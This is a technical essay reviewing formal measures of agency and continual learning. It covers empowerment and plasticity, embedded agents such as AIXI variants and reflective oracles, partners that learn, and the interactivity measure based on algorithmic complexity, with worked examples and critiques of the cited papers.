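Over ten steps with binary actions and observations, empowerment and plasticity cannot add up to more than 10 bits, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence and ten binary symbols have at most 10 bits of entropy. The table gives both quantities for four agent-environment pairs. The agents that repeat observations always start with heads.

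| Agent | Environment | Empowerment (bits) | Plasticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | Copies the action | 10 | 0 |
| Repeats the previous observation | Flips a coin | 0 | 9 |
| Flips a coin | Flips another coin | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the previous observation | Copies the action | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each observation is a coin flip that the action determines completely, so each of the ten steps adds 1 bit of empowerment. The observations carry no information about the next flip, so plasticity is zero. In the second row, each action is a coin flip that the previous observation determines, except the first action, which has no observation before it. This gives 9 bits of plasticity.

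For observations from step a to step b and actions from step c to step d, the preprint of the paper prints the limit as the smaller of

(b − a) log₂ |O| and (d − c) log₂ |A|,

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. In our example both expressions equal 9, yet the first row of the table reaches 10. The interval from 1 to 10 contains ten steps, so the correct factors are b − a + 1 and d − c + 1. Papernotes' *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a summary of the conference version, gives the limit in this form, so the slip seems to have been put right. The argument itself is unaffected. Plasticity can also reach 10 bits if the actions run from step 2 to step 11, because each of them then has an observation to repeat.

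### The mouse and the light switches

Abel, Bowling and their co-authors illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip does. The mouse has no control in room 0 and complete control in room n.

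Suppose there are 11 rooms and the mouse stays in one of them, trying at each step to turn the light on or off. The empowerment column shows the values when the mouse picks on or off at random, which maximizes empowerment. The plasticity column shows the values when it tries to repeat the light's last state, which maximizes plasticity in the long run.

| Room | Light does what the mouse chose | Highest empowerment (bits per step) | Highest plasticity (bits per step) |
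|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Even in room 0, the light matches the mouse's choice half the time by chance. The change along the corridor is gradual but uneven, because a lever that works half the time provides less than a fifth of the full empowerment.

If the coin's bias drifts, a mouse that stays in room 10 will never find out, because the coin no longer affects anything it sees. A mouse in room 0 sees every flip and could track the drift, but it cannot affect the light. An agent with complete control over its observations would have nothing to learn from them, however much was changing elsewhere.

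### What the trade-off does not show

Plasticity and empowerment conflict only when their sum is close to the limit. The third agent in the ten-step table has neither, so it could gain either without giving anything up. According to Hadi, Abel made the same point about the limit in his talk.

The theorem also applies to a specific pairing of agent and environment, not to what either could do in other pairings. The agent that repeats observations has 9 bits of plasticity in a coin-flipping environment, and the copying environment gives 10 bits of empowerment to an agent that flips coins. These values add up to 19 bits, well above the limit. But when the repeating agent is paired with the copying environment, as in the last row of the table, they produce heads forever and both measures are zero.

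The limit holds only when plasticity and empowerment are measured over the same interval of observations and the same interval of actions. A mouse can have high plasticity in the morning, in room 0, and high empowerment in the afternoon, in room 10. Over the whole day, the sum of the two is still limited, but neither has to be small. At Abel's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described a similar pattern in many animals, which are easily shaped and have little control when young, but are harder to shape and have more control as adults. The length of the interval also matters. Abel's example was a large language model, which may respond strongly to text within a conversation but show no plasticity over months if nobody updates its weights.

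An agent may even need control in order to learn. If the robot can read a notice only from close up, it has to drive to the notice before the notice can influence it. *Prediction and Empowerment* proves more generally that an agent without any control can never remove its uncertainty if reliable evidence is available only in certain situations and the environment doesn't bring those situations about by itself.

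Plasticity can be high without any learning, which is the main difficulty in using it to decide whether agents should keep learning. In changeable weather, a thermostat's readings influence its actions for as long as it works, but its rule never changes. Hadi reports Abel's argument that an agent whose model of the world can never be right must keep some plasticity. That seems correct, but the thermostat keeps some plasticity too. Abel and his co-authors suggest a stricter variant that measures how much observations influence the agent's choice of policy instead of its actions. The thermostat scores zero on this variant if each policy is a complete rule for responding to temperatures. As with their 2023 definition of continual learning, the result depends on which policies the designer lists.

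Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, study an agent that pursues plasticity for its own sake. At each step, its reward is the information that its new state carries about its next action, given its previous state and action. They tested the agent in a grid world with two rooms, one where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random place. The agent went to the random room because the unpredictable states there gave it the most to react to, even though nothing it saw could help it predict what would come next. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment.

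### The problem of deterministic environments

Abel and his co-authors prove that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because the formula treats the agent's earlier actions as known. Suppose a robot turns left whenever it bumps into a wall. If the building never changes, the robot's earlier moves determine every bump, so the bumps add no information once the moves are known. The robot therefore has zero plasticity even though it responds to walls.

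Their explanation is that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent had no alternatives to respond to. Considering a larger set E of environments doesn't raise the plasticity if each of them is deterministic, because the definition takes the maximum over E and every value is zero. Assigning a probability to each member of the set can raise it. If a coin flip decides which of two layouts the building has and nobody tells the robot the result, the two layouts together act as one random environment, and the robot's plasticity can be as high as 1 bit in total.

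The mirror result creates a matching problem for deterministic agents. If an agent's past observations fully determine its actions, those actions add nothing to a prediction made from the observations, so its empowerment is zero. This explains the zero that Lucas and Precup found, since they prove that a deterministic policy can always maximize their objective. It is also a problem for the suggestion by Abel and his co-authors that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A deterministic thermostat can keep a house warm all winter and still fail this test. It would pass if empowerment meant the most that any agent in its place could achieve, but then the measure would no longer describe the thermostat. Abel (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, acknowledges that directed information is less powerful than a full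 causal language. In causal terms, turning the heating off would change the temperature, whether or not anyone could have predicted that the thermostat would leave it on.

An agent inside a deterministic computation faces both problems at once. Once the starting pattern in the Game of Life is fixed, the grid's future has zero entropy, so no Shannon information can flow between its parts. The one-cell memory that passes on the digits of π has zero plasticity, even though it produces an endless sequence that never settles into a cycle.

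A random starting pattern makes the measures usable again, but only to a limited extent. If k cells start out random and the rest are fixed, everything that follows is a function of those k cells. Plasticity and empowerment over the entire future then cannot add up to more than k bits, so their average per step must shrink towards zero. A measure based on probabilities therefore can't detect unending adaptation in a deterministic world that starts with finitely many random cells. One alternative is algorithmic complexity, which uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities.

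Another possibility, which Abel and his co-authors consider especially promising for agents with limited resources, is to measure the influence of observations on the agent state:

I(O[a:b] → S[c:d]),

where S is the sequence of agent states. They give the example of an agent that can remember only five observations. By step seven it has forgotten some of what it saw, so a deterministic environment may look random to it.

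The idea is sound, but it requires more than replacing A with S in the formula. Suppose an agent stores only the latest observation from the earlier sequence of 100 ones and 100 zeros, which starts at a random point in its cycle. The formula conditions on all the agent's earlier states, which together form a complete record of the sequence so far, even though the agent itself has no such record. After the first switch between ones and zeros, that record determines every later observation, so later observations add nothing to the measured influence and the total never exceeds log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits.

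The criterion for continual learning by Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues avoids this because it treats only the agent's current state as known. An agent that remembers only the latest observation faces a 1% chance of a switch at every step, so each new observation gives it 0.08 bits of information on average for as long as the sequence lasts.

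## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Being embedded in its environment creates a problem even for an agent with a large memory. To predict everything in a building, a robot inside the building must predict the other robots and its own next move.

A robot inside the building can't store a complete record of the building, and extra memory doesn't help. The ten-cell automaton's memory has 1,024 possible states, but the automaton and one outside cell together have 2,048. Each new memory cell doubles both numbers, so the memory is still too small.

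But a description can be much shorter than a record. The rule of Conway's Game of Life takes only a few sentences to state, and it governs every cell on the grid, including the cells of any machine that stores the rule.

### Describing oneself and predicting oneself

A program can contain its own complete description. An instruction in English shows how:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

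An instruction can be written so that anyone who obeys it produces an exact copy of the whole instruction. This causes no infinite regress, because the instruction contains quoted words that are used twice, once as an instruction and once as text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this result. Whatever a program is meant to do with a piece of program text, some version of it can do with its own text. A delivery robot could therefore carry and reason about the full code of its own controller.

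Prediction is harder. Suppose somebody claims to have a program P that predicts any robot's next turn. P takes a complete description of the robot and its situation, and returns "left" or "right" before the robot moves. Now build a robot that does three things at a crossing:

1. It obtains its own description, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. It runs P on that description.
3. It turns the opposite way.

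If P returns "left", the robot turns right, and if P returns "right", it turns left. If P never returns an answer, the robot waits at the crossing forever and P has predicted nothing. So no program P can correctly predict every robot's behavior.

This argument applies only if the robot receives the prediction before it acts and can contradict it. A thermostat with a spare processor could correctly predict its own switching, and an observer who kept the prediction secret might be right about the robot every time. The argument rules out infallible self-prediction in an agent that can defy the prediction, but not self-prediction that is usually correct.

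Too much certainty about itself can also harm an agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants only money and can take either $5 or $10. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. To find the probability of some result if it takes the $10, it divides the probability of taking the $10 and getting that result by the probability of taking the $10. Both probabilities are zero, so the answer is undefined.

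An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because a false premise implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant show that one such agent, given enough time to search, proves this statement and takes the $5 because of it. Further learning does not correct the mistake.

### AIXI and the grain of truth

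AIXI, an ideal agent that sits outside its environment, avoids these difficulties by never modelling itself. It gives each program that could be computing its environment an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. As observations come in, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match them and plans with the rest.

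*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard result that limits the total prediction loss of a Bayesian predictor of this kind in terms of the initial weight it gives the true hypothesis. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's expected loss over all time is at most 100 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start. This limit holds however much the environment changes, provided that one of the hypotheses describes the changes.

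The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have positive weight. Some researchers, following the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, say such beliefs contain a grain of truth. Others call the assumption realizability.

A learner may never settle on one hypothesis if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, a run with six more heads than tails leaves the learner 4,096 to 1 in favour of 80%, and a later run of tails reverses this. The learner switches between the two hypotheses forever, and its predictions never improve.

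If the fair coin starts with a weight of one in a million, the learner favours it by about 4,900 to 1 after 50 heads and 50 tails. A learner can therefore revise its beliefs endlessly because its hypotheses are bad, even if the world isn't changing.

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but not AIXI itself. Each hypothesis is an environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, without a bound on the remaining error. AIXI chooses actions by comparing expected rewards, and a program that has only rising lower bounds on two numbers may never determine which is larger. No such program can reproduce AIXI's choices, so the hypotheses exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI and any description of the whole world that includes AIXI itself.

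Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses fails when two agents model each other. If the first agent adds the second one's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add that new policy to its hypotheses, which may change its own behaviour, and so on. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

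### Moving AIXI inside its environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embedding in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the most extreme degree, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. To them, this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The embedded automaton described earlier assumes more, since it has fixed regions for input, memory and output.

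Wyeth and Hutter study a much smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts (observations and rewards) and treats its own actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" predicts the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program might generate both.

The test environment, about the simplest possible, copies each binary action back as the reward. Ordinary AIXI gives the correct sequence of rewards a probability of at least some fixed positive number, whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives that probability to zero, so it never permanently learns that the environment is copying.

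This failure depends on a sequence of actions that no program can generate and that Wyeth and Hutter choose to be as damaging as possible. They use the worst case because joint AIXI's choices also lie outside its own hypotheses, so nothing useful is guaranteed about its actions. But joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, and whether it behaves well in practice is still an open question.

The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one also removes the failure in the copying environment. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but nobody has settled the question.

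### Reflective oracles

Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses to include the agent itself. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduces an oracle for questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

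The oracle's random answers avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction.
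- If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer no. Then 1 − q would be 1, another contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may flip a coin, and everything is consistent.

A robot can defy the forecast "you will turn left" by turning right, but reversing "you will turn left with probability one half" gives the same forecast. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that there is an oracle that can make such probabilistic forecasts for all machines at once.

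*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, uses such an oracle to build a set of environments that can contain the best Bayesian agent. An agent's beliefs then contain a grain of truth even when it shares the world with equally powerful Bayesian agents.

Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, though we may never be able to tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI. They regard the resulting agent as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation.

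The same tools work for an agent that predicts itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has separate beliefs about its environment and about which policy it is running. It plans only one step ahead, assuming that it will then behave as predicted. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the agent's hypotheses included its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to satisfy that assumption with a reflective oracle.

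### Beliefs about a universe that includes the agent

Self-AIXI has a model of itself but treats it as separate from its model of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts. If h is the history so far, w(λ) is the current weight of universe λ, and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes' predictions, then after action a the new weight is

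w′(λ) = w(λ) × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h),

and after percept e it becomes

w″(λ) = w′(λ) × λ(e | h, a) ÷ ρ(e | h, a).

AIXI makes only the second kind of update. The first lets an agent learn about the world from its own behaviour.

For example, suppose two robots of the same model meet at a narrow door, and each must decide at the same moment whether to give way. One robot considers two universes equally likely. In the first, robots of this model give way with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. Before acting, it therefore predicts that the other robot will give way with probability 0.5. If it gives way itself, its probability for the first universe rises to 0.9, and its probability that the other robot also gives way rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it had separate beliefs about itself and its environment, its prediction for the other robot would stay at 0.5.

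Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent like the robot should use this when choosing what to do. Under evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, an agent evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action would cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When playing against an exact copy of itself, an evidential agent cooperates and a causal agent betrays. The updates above make the agent's predictions more accurate if such similarities exist, but they don't settle which theory is right.

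The main theorem about prediction needs a grain of truth, meaning that the actual universe, including the agent, has positive weight. The agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions then converge to the correct probabilities, with probability one. For the agent to plan as well, every action must keep some positive probability in its model, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. This prevents the division by zero in the $5 and $10 example. They point out that an embedded agent's initial beliefs affect its actions and so help determine which universe is the actual one.

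| Agent | What it predicts | Beliefs about itself and its environment | Is there a grain of truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | None about itself | Not if the environment contains another AIXI |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Separate | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Joint AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | Linked | No |
| Embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Percepts and their own actions | Linked | Yes, with an oracle |

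Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes to supply the grain of truth. They also define an alternative for this purpose, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over machines that can consult its predictions. They prove that one exists, though there may be several for the same initial weights. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't assign arbitrary probabilities to computations that never finish. But all agents that use it must share the same initial beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

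These agents are far from anything that could be built, because they have unlimited capacity: they average over infinitely many programs and consult oracles that no program can fully replace. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents is a practical counterpart, because it doesn't have to simulate each agent in turn to predict agents that predict one another. But such a network may predict badly, and the convergence theorem does not cover it.

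The theorem implies that the agent's predictions converge even if the universe contains other agents that learn forever. The agent keeps recording what happens, as the POMDP robot updates its belief state, but its total loss is finite, so the average amount left to gain per step shrinks to zero. An environment full of learners therefore doesn't by itself force an ideal agent to keep learning new rules. An agent does need to keep learning them if its hypotheses leave something out, which is true of every agent with a finite memory in a sufficiently complicated world.

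### When a partner changes

Most reinforcement learning agents don't model their partners' learning. They treat the other agents as part of the environment, which then seems to change whenever a partner does. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies how long what an agent learned in earlier episodes stays useful in this situation.

Suppose a second robot at a junction opens either the main door or a side door, and our delivery robot has to go through whichever is open. The rules of the building never change. If the second robot's policy π is fixed during an episode, we can fold it into the environment by averaging over what it might do:

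P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s).

Here a is our robot's action, b is the second robot's, and s and s′ are the current and next states. The result is an ordinary MDP that gives our robot the same probabilities and expected rewards as the original two-robot problem. If the second robot learns between episodes, π changes, so our robot faces a different MDP in each episode.

Malenfant looks for patterns of steps that successful episodes have in common, such as finding a key, reaching a door and opening it. The coverage of a pattern is the share of successful episodes that contain it, and the patterns with high coverage form an "invariant core". The core is fragile if its patterns must appear in every success. Suppose all successful deliveries use the main door. If the second robot then opens the side door with any positive probability, the main door drops out of the core. The first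 version of the paper, from March 2026, emphasised that the core could shrink or vanish after small changes.

The revised version shows that a pattern lasts longer if it needs only high coverage. Let m be the amount of coverage that can be lost before the pattern no longer qualifies, p₀ the share of episodes that succeeded at the start, and T the greatest number of moves in an episode. If the partner's action probabilities shift by at most d between episodes, the pattern is certain to qualify for at least

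m × p₀ ÷ (d × T)

episodes, rounded down. Suppose the main door starts with 95% coverage and needs 85%, half of all episodes succeed, and each has at most ten moves. If the second robot's probabilities shift by at most 0.001 per episode, the guarantee lasts for 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.001 × 10) = 5 episodes. A partner that learns half as fast doubles this. The success rate matters because if only half the episodes succeed, a change concentrated among the successes counts double.

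The formula gives a worst-case lifetime for the pattern, which can last forever if the partner stops changing or changes in some unrelated way. The lifetime has a matching upper limit, also inversely proportional to the learning rate, only if the partner keeps changing in a direction that erodes the pattern. A pattern can also survive while the robot loses the ability to carry it out, and Malenfant shows that monitoring coverage alone would not detect this loss.

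In a small two-player corridor, exact calculations matched the predicted relation between lifetime and learning rate almost perfectly, which confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence about larger problems. Malenfant also used falling coverage as a warning of failure in two experiments planned in advance, each with 64 runs. The warnings were scored by average precision, which is 1 when every coming failure ranks above every non-failure. In a control task, coverage scored 0.592 and a falling reward scored 0.355. Switching strategy when coverage gave a warning earned a reward of 0.9944, almost the same as switching with perfect foresight. In an image classification task, coverage had a much smaller advantage, scoring 0.384 against 0.345 for the comparison signal.

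Of the three experiments, only the third, in a foraging game with learned partners, traces the whole chain from a learning partner to a failure. In that experiment, a recent fall in coverage scored 0.971, compared with 0.743 for falling reward. But it used only eight pairings, and Malenfant chose the recent fall in coverage as a measure after the planned measure had scored just 0.526. The result is suggestive and needs a fresh test.

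The theory assumes that our robot sees the full state and that partners stay fixed within each episode. If the second robot learns during an episode or remembers earlier ones, its memory has to be part of the state. Our robot then faces a single unchanging problem again, but a larger one, and it usually can't see its partner's memory.

### Modelling only what actually happens

The agent's own behaviour can also make its world easier to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations after any actions the agent might take. An agent model predicts actions after any observations the agent might receive. A joint model predicts only the sequence that the agent and environment actually produce together. The smallest complete model of each kind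 treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

In one example, an agent reads a hidden bit through a noisy sensor. One action resets the bit by a fair coin flip and the other leaves it alone. Suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time. If the agent resets the bit and then keeps leaving it alone, a series of identical readings raises its confidence in the bit's value to 90%, 98.8%, 99.86% and so on. Each level gives a slightly different prediction of the next reading, so a complete environment model needs infinitely many states.

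If the environment is connected to a simple controller that leaves the bit alone once or twice after each reset and then resets it again, longer series of readings never occur. The complete joint model then has only five states. From it, Baltieri and colleagues derive an environment model restricted to actions that the controller might take. This model has six states, the five from the joint model and one that stands for "this never happens". They prove in general that such a restricted model has at most one state more than the joint model.

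An embedded agent may therefore be able to predict its own life completely with a small model, even if it could never model everything its environment might do. But the proof assumes that the agent and its environment always interact in the same way. If the controller learns to leave the bit alone three times in a row, it reaches a situation for which the six-state model has no prediction. Nor can it use that model to predict whether the extra reading would be worthwhile, because the model covers only what the old controller did. A controller that keeps trying new behaviour therefore has to keep extending its model.

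## Interactivity: a proposed measure of continued adaptation

Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity to measure how well an agent keeps adapting. It is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past behaviour makes that future predictable. They measure complexity by the length of computer programs rather than probabilities. Interactivity can therefore be above zero in a deterministic environment such as the Game of Life, where plasticity and empowerment are both zero once the starting pattern is fixed.

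### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look irregular. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

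The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Andrei Kolmogorov defined the amount of information in y about x as K(x) − K(x | y). *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) repeats this definition.

These lengths depend on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine that runs the programs. But any general-purpose language can run another language's programs through a translator, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, conclude that the exact complexity of a single string means little, and that the theory is about how complexity grows with length. The figures below leave out fixed amounts such as the translator's length. Lewandowski and colleagues use the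 environment as the reference machine, which is possible because a universal environment can run any program.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with K above a million bits, and print that string. But that program would be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's K. A computer can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general it can't tell whether it has found the shortest.

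### Three sequences

In the definition of interactivity, the behaviour bₜ at step t is the pair of the agent's input and output. For a horizon of T steps, interactivity is

K(b[t:t+T−1]) − K(b[t:t+T−1] | b[0:t−1]).

This is Kolmogorov's measure of how much information the past contains about the future. Suppose each step adds one bit of behaviour, 10,000 steps have passed, and the horizon is another 10,000 steps.

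| Behaviour | Complexity of the future | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Random bits | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 0 |
| A random 1,000-bit block, repeated forever | About 1,000 | About 0 | About 1,000 |

A program that prints the repeated sequence without any input has to contain the block, but a program given the past can copy the block from there.

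Shannon's measures would give a different result for the third sequence. As Grünwald and Vitányi point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), a source that is certain to produce one particular string has zero entropy, however complex the string is. If the block is fixed in advance, the past therefore carries no Shannon information about the future. The interactivity is still about 1,000 bits, and it stays there forever because the measure counts each new stretch of behaviour afresh.

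A deterministic environment still limits an agent's interactivity. A program could reproduce the agent's behaviour by storing the grid's rule, its starting pattern, the agent's location and the numbers t and T, and then running the whole grid. Interactivity therefore cannot exceed the length of that program. Most of that length is fixed, and t adds only about 40 bits after a trillion steps. If an infinite grid starts from a simple pattern, every agent in it has low interactivity for an extremely long time, even if the grid looks chaotic, because K does not count a program's running time.

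### Testing the thesis on a recording

Lewandowski and colleagues propose an "interactivity thesis": "Interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour." They call it a thesis rather than a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical. They argue that interactivity can be low either because the agent's behaviour is simple, and so limited in range, or because it is complex but unpredictable from past experience. In both cases, they consider the agent's capability for adaptation limited.

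Even if this is right, it shows only that adaptive agents should score highly, not that agents with high scores adapt. The repeated block is a counterexample. Suppose a machine has 1,000 random bits in memory and a ten-bit pointer. At each step it outputs the bit at the pointer and moves the pointer forward one place, returning to the start after the last bit. Its interactivity is about 1,000 bits for as long as it runs, but nothing that happens to it changes what it does.

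An agent that had discovered a simple law might have lower interactivity than this machine. If all its behaviour followed from a law 300 bits long, its interactivity could not be much above 300 bits, because the shortest program for its future behaviour would be little longer than the law. In a 2008 chapter, Grünwald and Vitányi distinguish meaningful information in a set of astronomical observations, such as the laws of gravity, from accidental information, such as measurement errors. Interactivity counts any information that the past and future share, whether meaningful or accidental.

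An agent can also adapt forever and score close to zero. The single-number learner described earlier has to keep adjusting its prediction on an endless alternation of 100 ones and 100 zeros, yet a very short program can generate both the sequence and the learner's predictions. This learner might do more in a harder environment. The thesis is about capability, but interactivity depends on the behaviour an agent actually produces, so a capable agent can score low in a simple environment.

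Another difficulty is that interactivity barely depends on the direction of time, although learning does. Any two strings contain the same amount of information about each other, apart from a difference that grows only logarithmically. A later stretch of an agent's life therefore contains almost as much information about an earlier stretch as the earlier one contains about the later. Lewandowski and colleagues describe their measure as asymmetric, but the asymmetry is no larger than this logarithmic difference.

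### Does a moving pointer count as learning?

Lewandowski and colleagues, in proving their second theorem, treat an automaton that has stopped learning as one that has stopped updating its internal state. The replaying machine's pointer is part of its internal state, so in this sense the machine never stops learning. If the pointer froze, the machine would output the same bit forever and its interactivity would fall to about zero, so it would seem that the machine had to keep learning to score well.

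Under the criterion that Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues proposed in 2024, the machine isn't learning, because its previous state fully determines its next one, whatever it observes. Csaky also includes memory and policy parameters in the agent's internal state, but suggests recording changes in the parameters separately, to distinguish resource-intensive learning from reaction. If the stored block counts as the machine's parameters, the recorded change is zero. These stricter accounts fit the ordinary meaning of learning better, since a clock also updates its state at every step but doesn't learn.

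Lewandowski and colleagues also speculate that an agent that can sustain a certain level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including behaviour that earns the most reward. The same replaying machine casts doubt on this, because it has enough memory to store any other 1,000-bit block but cannot write one there. The speculation is more plausible for agents that reach their interactivity by learning, but they cannot be identified from the score alone.

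### What Theorem 1 claims

Theorem 1 states that the highest interactivity an embedded agent can achieve lies between two limits that depend on its capacity. If C is the capacity, the proof arrives at

αC − O(1) < highest interactivity ≤ C + O(1),

where α is less than 1 and O(1) is an amount that doesn't depend on the agent.

Interactivity has an upper limit of about C. It is at most the complexity of the future behaviour, because the conditional complexity that we subtract can't be negative. The complexity of that behaviour is at most about C, because the automaton generates it.

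The second step works only if the measure of capacity includes the automaton's functions as well as its memory. An automaton whose memory holds only a ten-bit counter can replay a 1,000-bit block if its output function contains the block as a table. The proof doesn't specify this measure, but we can take C to be the number of bits in a complete description of the automaton, including its present memory. The description of the behaviour must also include the horizon T, which adds about 20 bits if T is a million.

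For the lower limit, Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent that uses the share αC of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton and the rest to store its recent inputs and outputs. The agent goes through every possible future of length T and picks the next output that leads to a future as complex as possible on its own and as simple as possible given the stored history. They acknowledge that this takes a great deal of computation, but argue that it is feasible if α is small enough.

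The search cannot always create the complexity it looks for. Suppose the agent starts with an empty memory and receives constant input. The search program and a few numbers such as C and α then determine its whole future, so the complexity of its behaviour can't be much greater than the length of that program. The same argument showed that K is uncomputable. A search limited to small automata might pick outputs that are complex relative to those automata, but they would still be simple by the definition of K.

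The lower limit still holds because the theorem is about the best agent of a given capacity, which is at least as interactive as the replaying machine. That machine can fill nearly all its memory with random bits and use only a small part for the pointer and the machinery, so its interactivity can be close to C.

If the agent receives no outside input, the upper limit is also about C, so no learning agent of the same capacity could do noticeably better than a recording. This makes the interactivity thesis hard to defend in the setting where the theorem is most secure.

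### An environment that repeats a larger block

The second step in the argument for the upper limit, that the automaton generates the behaviour, fails when the agent's inputs vary, because the definition counts inputs as part of behaviour and the environment generates the inputs. The following objection and its remedies do not come from the paper.

Suppose the environment repeats a random block of a million bits, and the agent has a one-cell memory and outputs each bit one step late. After one full pass through the block, the next million steps have a complexity of about a million bits on their own, but almost none given the past. The agent's interactivity is therefore about a million bits, although the agent can be described in a few bits. An agent that ignored its input and always output zero would score the same. A longer block would raise the score, so the agent's capacity places no upper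 limit on its interactivity. This example is possible in Life, because a large machine elsewhere on the grid could store the block and send it to the agent.

The agent could not use this predictability. The conditional complexity assumes access to the whole past and unlimited computing power, but the agent remembers only one bit.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue informally for the upper limit. Over a longer horizon, an agent's behaviour depends on a larger region of the environment. If the past predicted the future, it would also have to predict this growing region, which eventually exceeds the agent's capacity. In this example the region does grow, but predicting the agent's inputs requires only the repeating block, which the past contains even though the agent doesn't.

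The upper limit does hold, apart from small terms, in some settings:

- **The agent receives no outside input.** Its own description then determines everything it does. This is the case in the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, where the agent observes only its own actions.
- **A simple process produces the inputs.** The limit becomes C plus the complexity of that process. For constant input or the digits of π, this adds little.

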